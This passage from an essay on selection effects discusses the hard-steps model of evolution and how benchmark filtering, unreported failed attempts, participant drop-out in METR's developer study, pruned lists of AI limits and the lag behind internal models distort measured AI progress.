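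Mills and colleagues present a testable alternative to the hard-steps model. They do not claim to have disproved that model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable, and they accept that the build-up of oxygen could itself have been an improbable event. To test their idea, researchers would work out what conditions each step needed and when the Earth first provided them. They would also look harder for repeats of these steps that were lost or suppressed. Telescopes could help too, because oxygen-rich air should be common on old enough Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps, but rare if photosynthesis was one.

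Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of this alternative. They assumed that the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough, and that intelligence also could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. These assumptions made short expected times much more plausible. Even so, the analysis gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence was below one in a trillion, mostly because their starting beliefs allowed for extremely long times, which the dates could not rule out.

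The oxygen argument weakens Carter's case because it supplies a reason for the match that he dismissed as a coincidence. Some explanations for the slow rise of oxygen involve the gradual cooling of the Earth's interior, which takes billions of years for ordinary physical reasons. It is not very surprising if such a process takes about as long as a star like the Sun lasts. Since our date favours an enormous expected time over a matching one by only 1.6 to 1 in the simple case, even a moderately good reason to expect a match can reverse the conclusion. The timing would then be poor evidence that the steps were hard, though this would not show that they were easy.

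### Since the split from chimpanzees

If Carter's model is right, the evolution of minds probably took few hard steps, since twenty would fit the date of our appearance about seven times worse than four. The model also implies that at most one of them is likely to have happened since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, roughly 7 million years ago. If there were four hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other three could fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last 7 million is about $3 \times 7/4{,}500$, or 1 in 200. With seven steps it is still only about 1 in 100. Hanson goes further and allows at most one hard step in the last 100 million years.

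Even one hard step is doubtful if it became possible only after the split, because it would then have taken less than 7 million years, which is just as improbable. One is more plausible if animals had already been able to take it for hundreds of millions of years. Hanson points out that brains have grown fairly steadily relative to bodies, in both birds and mammals, since the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. That looks more like gradual progress than a long wait for one lucky event, though he leaves open the possibility of a late hard step towards language.

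This gives some support to the argument from evolution that human-level AI is feasible, but it doesn't show how hard the engineering would be. Even if evolution had only a few hard steps, one of them could have been of almost any difficulty. The dates don't show whether that step was one engineers can skip, such as the origin of complex cells, or one they may have to face, such as the design of a nervous system.

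A step can also be far harder for evolution than for a designer. Suppose a step requires 40 features, each with two options, to be right at once. If partial success brings no advantage, natural selection cannot favour it, and evolution has to find one combination in about a trillion by chance. An engineer who can test the features separately needs at most 80 tests.

The reverse can also happen, because "easy" in this model only means quick compared with billions of years. A step that usually takes 50 million years counts as easy, even though countless animals live and die in that time. The few million years between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and ourselves suggest that an ape's brain needed relatively little change to become a human one, but engineers did not start with an ape's brain.

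## How does selection distort the record of AI progress?

Evolution offers a single success to study, but AI researchers have published thousands of test scores, proofs and experiments. Nobody's survival depended on those results, so they are subject to ordinary selection effects, like those that keep incidents out of public databases. Some of these effects make AI progress look faster than it is, and others slower.

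### Questions that models had already failed

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

The early scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) were low partly because of how its makers chose the questions. They first tested each question on several leading models, including o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model got it right. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The same models scored between 2.7% and 8% on the finished exam. They did not all score zero because a model can answer the same question differently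 on different tries. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

A small example shows how such a filter affects later scores. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model answers 700 correctly. The examiners keep the other 300. A rival model of equal skill also answers 700 of the 1,000 correctly but makes some different mistakes, so 100 of its correct answers are among the 300. A better model later answers 850 correctly, including 200 of the 300.

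| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 300 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Used for filtering | 70% | 0% |
| Equally skilled rival | 70% | 33% |
| Later, better model | 85% | 67% |

Half of the rise from 0 to 67% comes from switching to a model that the examiners did not filter against. The other half reflects a real improvement of 15 points, which the exam inflates to 33.

In the real exam, switching to models that were not used for filtering made little difference. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 3.0% and 6.6%. Models of that generation evidently failed on mostly the same questions, so being left out of the filtering added a few points at most, which cannot explain a rise of 66 points.

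Selection stretched the apparent gain much more here. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question the models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Some attempts were probably rewordings of the same question, but the models of the time, taken together, could probably handle about 81% of what the experts tried. If Fable 5.2 can handle all of that and 74.2% of the rest, it would score about 95% on everything the experts tried. The same progress then looks like a rise from 81% to 95% on all the attempts, or from 8% to 74% on the exam. On either measure, the gain is large, because the new model fails on only about a quarter of the questions that the old ones got wrong.

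Part of the difference may come from the tools, since o1 had none, though the makers tried to remove questions that a model could answer with an easy web search. They also kept some questions private, because models may have seen the public ones in training.

Comparing models with people is a useful check, because filtering a test against old models cannot raise a new model's performance above that of humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

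The filter can also make progress look slower near the top of the scale. A question with a wrong official answer will almost always get through, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the example had wrong answers, all 20 would probably be among the 300 kept, and their share would rise from 2% to about 7%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a model that scores 74% would be answering nearly nine in ten of the other questions correctly.

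Benchmark designers can avoid this distortion by choosing all the questions before testing any model on them, and by keeping the easy ones. If they want only hard questions, they can still publish how many they rejected and how the models did on those.

### Successes without a count of attempts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced new results on ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of its next model, Astra. It puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but doesn't give the number of problems the company tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that there was no news of how many problems had cost as much without yielding a solution. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra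 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as confirming that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

The mathematician Terence Tao considers selective reporting a general fault in the evidence. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the costs and the amount of human help.

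None of this casts doubt on the proofs, because a correct proof settles its question however many attempts it took. By contrast, if a drug company ran twenty trials and published only the best one, the result could easily be luck. OpenAI also supplied versions of all ten arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The number of attempts matters more for proofs that nobody has checked. If one failed attempt in 100 looked convincing enough to publish, 4,000 failures would produce 40 false results.

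A success rate helps show whether AI is likely to solve the next problem, what that will cost, and whether models are improving. A company that tries 100 problems and solves 5% of them has five results to announce. If it tries 4,000 the next year with the same model and the same success rate, it will have 200. Anyone who counts only announcements will see a fortyfold improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. Leaving out failures can therefore make progress look faster than it is.

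OpenAI did give a denominator for its next release, on 6 October. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. The paper also notes that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. That rate comes from a different list of problems, so the fall doesn't mean that AI became worse at mathematics.

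To compare models or track them over time, researchers need to give them the same problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 open conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, picked the most interesting and apparently difficult ones in advance. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none.

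Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. One was a question Erdős had asked in 1931, when he was 18. A press release could have said that AI had solved five famous problems, and it would have been true. The full record also shows that:

- the two successes in the main test cost $218 and $247, but the expected cost of a solution was about $10,000 once the failures were included
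- all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures
- Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures

Repeated attempts also help to separate skill from luck. Astra settled those two conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, while each of the other models failed at both. This consistency is stronger evidence that Astra is better than the other models than the count of two solutions to none, which would be weak evidence alone. Astra was less reliable on the other three conjectures, which it settled in four attempts out of ten.

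Even this list is filtered, because Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved three famous ones. If he had drawn up the list in April and included those three, OpenAI's models would have succeeded on five of 71 problems, or 7% instead of 3%. Like Humanity's Last Exam, a list of open problems leaves out what AI can already do, so the first scores on it make AI look weaker.

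First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this by using problems that people have solved but not yet published. For its October test, the organisers chose ten problems and gave each system one try at each. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the project published everything (*Third Batch*, 2026). First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved nine problems and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each solved two more than the corresponding system had in the previous batch, tested in the spring.

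Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, and the gain of two could partly reflect an easier set of problems. The score also depends on whether it includes problems the system didn't answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system, Siege, gave no answer to five of the ten problems and solved three of the rest. Its score is therefore 30% of all the problems, or 60% of those it answered.

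A ratio can mislead even when somebody reports every attempt. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 problems from Bloom's website and classified 13 as "addressed". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because in eight of the 13 cases the agent had found an existing solution in the literature. The website had listed those problems as open only because nobody had noticed that they were solved, and the same may be true of others among the 700. A useful report therefore has to include both numbers, a definition of success, and an account of how the problems got onto the list.

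### Developers who won't work without AI

Selection can distort even a randomised experiment in which researchers try to avoid unreported failures by deciding in advance what to compare and then counting every result. People can refuse to take part, and they may refuse for reasons connected with the result.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran such an experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools are not useful in general, but the result applied only to skilled people working on software they knew well, with the tools of early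 2025.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

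METR doesn't trust the new figures, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

An experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI. With AI, half the tasks take nine hours and the other half take two, so AI cuts the total time by 45%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI cuts to two hours, the measured saving will be 33%, and if they hold back all of them, it will be 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only ensures a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit.

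Developers can also abandon tasks after they are assigned. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose four tasks would take 2, 4, 6 and 20 hours without AI, an average of 8, and an average of 3 hours with it. If the developer abandons the 20-hour task when AI is forbidden, the average without AI falls to 4 hours. AI then appears to save 25% of the time when it saves more than 60%.

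METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, but other problems make even that uncertain. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away whatever they thought of AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers by giving more weight to the observed ones most like them. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it finds a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the unadjusted data. The gap shows how much the estimate could change, but the true speedup could still be outside that range, because reweighting assumes that the missing tasks resemble some of the observed ones.

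The bias is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who refuse will tend to be the ones who gain most from it. Experiments of this type will therefore make progress look slower than it is. Asking developers how much time they save is not a good substitute, because METR's earlier study found such estimates quite unreliable.

The best remedy is to prevent drop-outs and count any that still occur. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it sets the tasks itself. Developers then couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI, though the assigned tasks may be less like their normal work. METR could also forbid some developers to use AI at all, instead of deciding task by task, but then even more people might refuse to join. With any design, researchers should keep every assigned task in the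 count and report how the result would change if the unfinished ones had been very quick or very slow.

### Limits that drop off the list

Lists of what AI cannot do, like lists of open problems, drop items once they are solved. Suppose a writer keeps a list of ten things AI can't do. Each year AI masters four of them, and the writer replaces those with four new ones. After five years AI has mastered 20 things, but the list still has ten items, and a reader who sees only the latest version will think nothing has changed.

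Something like this happened in reports on First Proof. After the first batch in February 2026, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". After the second batch, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. By October the best system solved nine, and First Proof's main criticisms of the leading systems concerned their writing and citations. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Each report fairly described AI's weaknesses at the time, but someone who read only the October criticisms would not learn that correctness had been a much bigger problem a few months earlier.

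*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, plans to change a problem's status when somebody solves it, so that researchers don't waste time on it. To measure progress as well, the maintainers of such a list need only keep the solved problems on it and record who or what solved each one and when. Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures can be used to measure progress for years if nobody removes the solved ones.

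Selecting only sceptics' failed predictions, such as Pinker's about arithmetic, has the opposite effect and makes progress look faster. Such a list leaves out the predictions that came true, just as Mueller's list of failed warnings left out the warnings that came true.

Dated predictions guard against both errors if people write them down in advance and check all of them. In 2025, Phan and colleagues called it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. Their prediction was more specific than most because it included a test, a threshold and a date. But it is hard to mark right or wrong, because something can be plausible and still not happen. Numerical probabilities are easier to check, at least when a forecaster has given enough of them.

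### Models the public hasn't seen

Outside researchers can usually test only the models that companies have released, which may be well behind the best ones. OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August but did not release GPT-6 Astra until early September, more than a month later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The gap could be much longer for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

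When public models lag behind internal ones, AI looks less capable than it is, but the speed of progress looks wrong only if the lag changes. If public models are always three months behind, outsiders see every improvement three months late but measure the right speed. Suppose instead that the best internal model improves by one point a month, and over a year the lag grows from one month to six. Internal models gain 12 points, but public models gain only 7. If the lag then shrank to one month over the next year, public models would gain 17 points, and outsiders might think that progress had suddenly accelerated.

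Company announcements about internal models fill some of this gap, but companies choose which results to announce and often leave out failures. Independent tests of public models can include every failure but miss the newest systems. Testers need access before release to report every failure of those systems. Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on the same terms as four other models, and reported its 66 failures along with its two successes.
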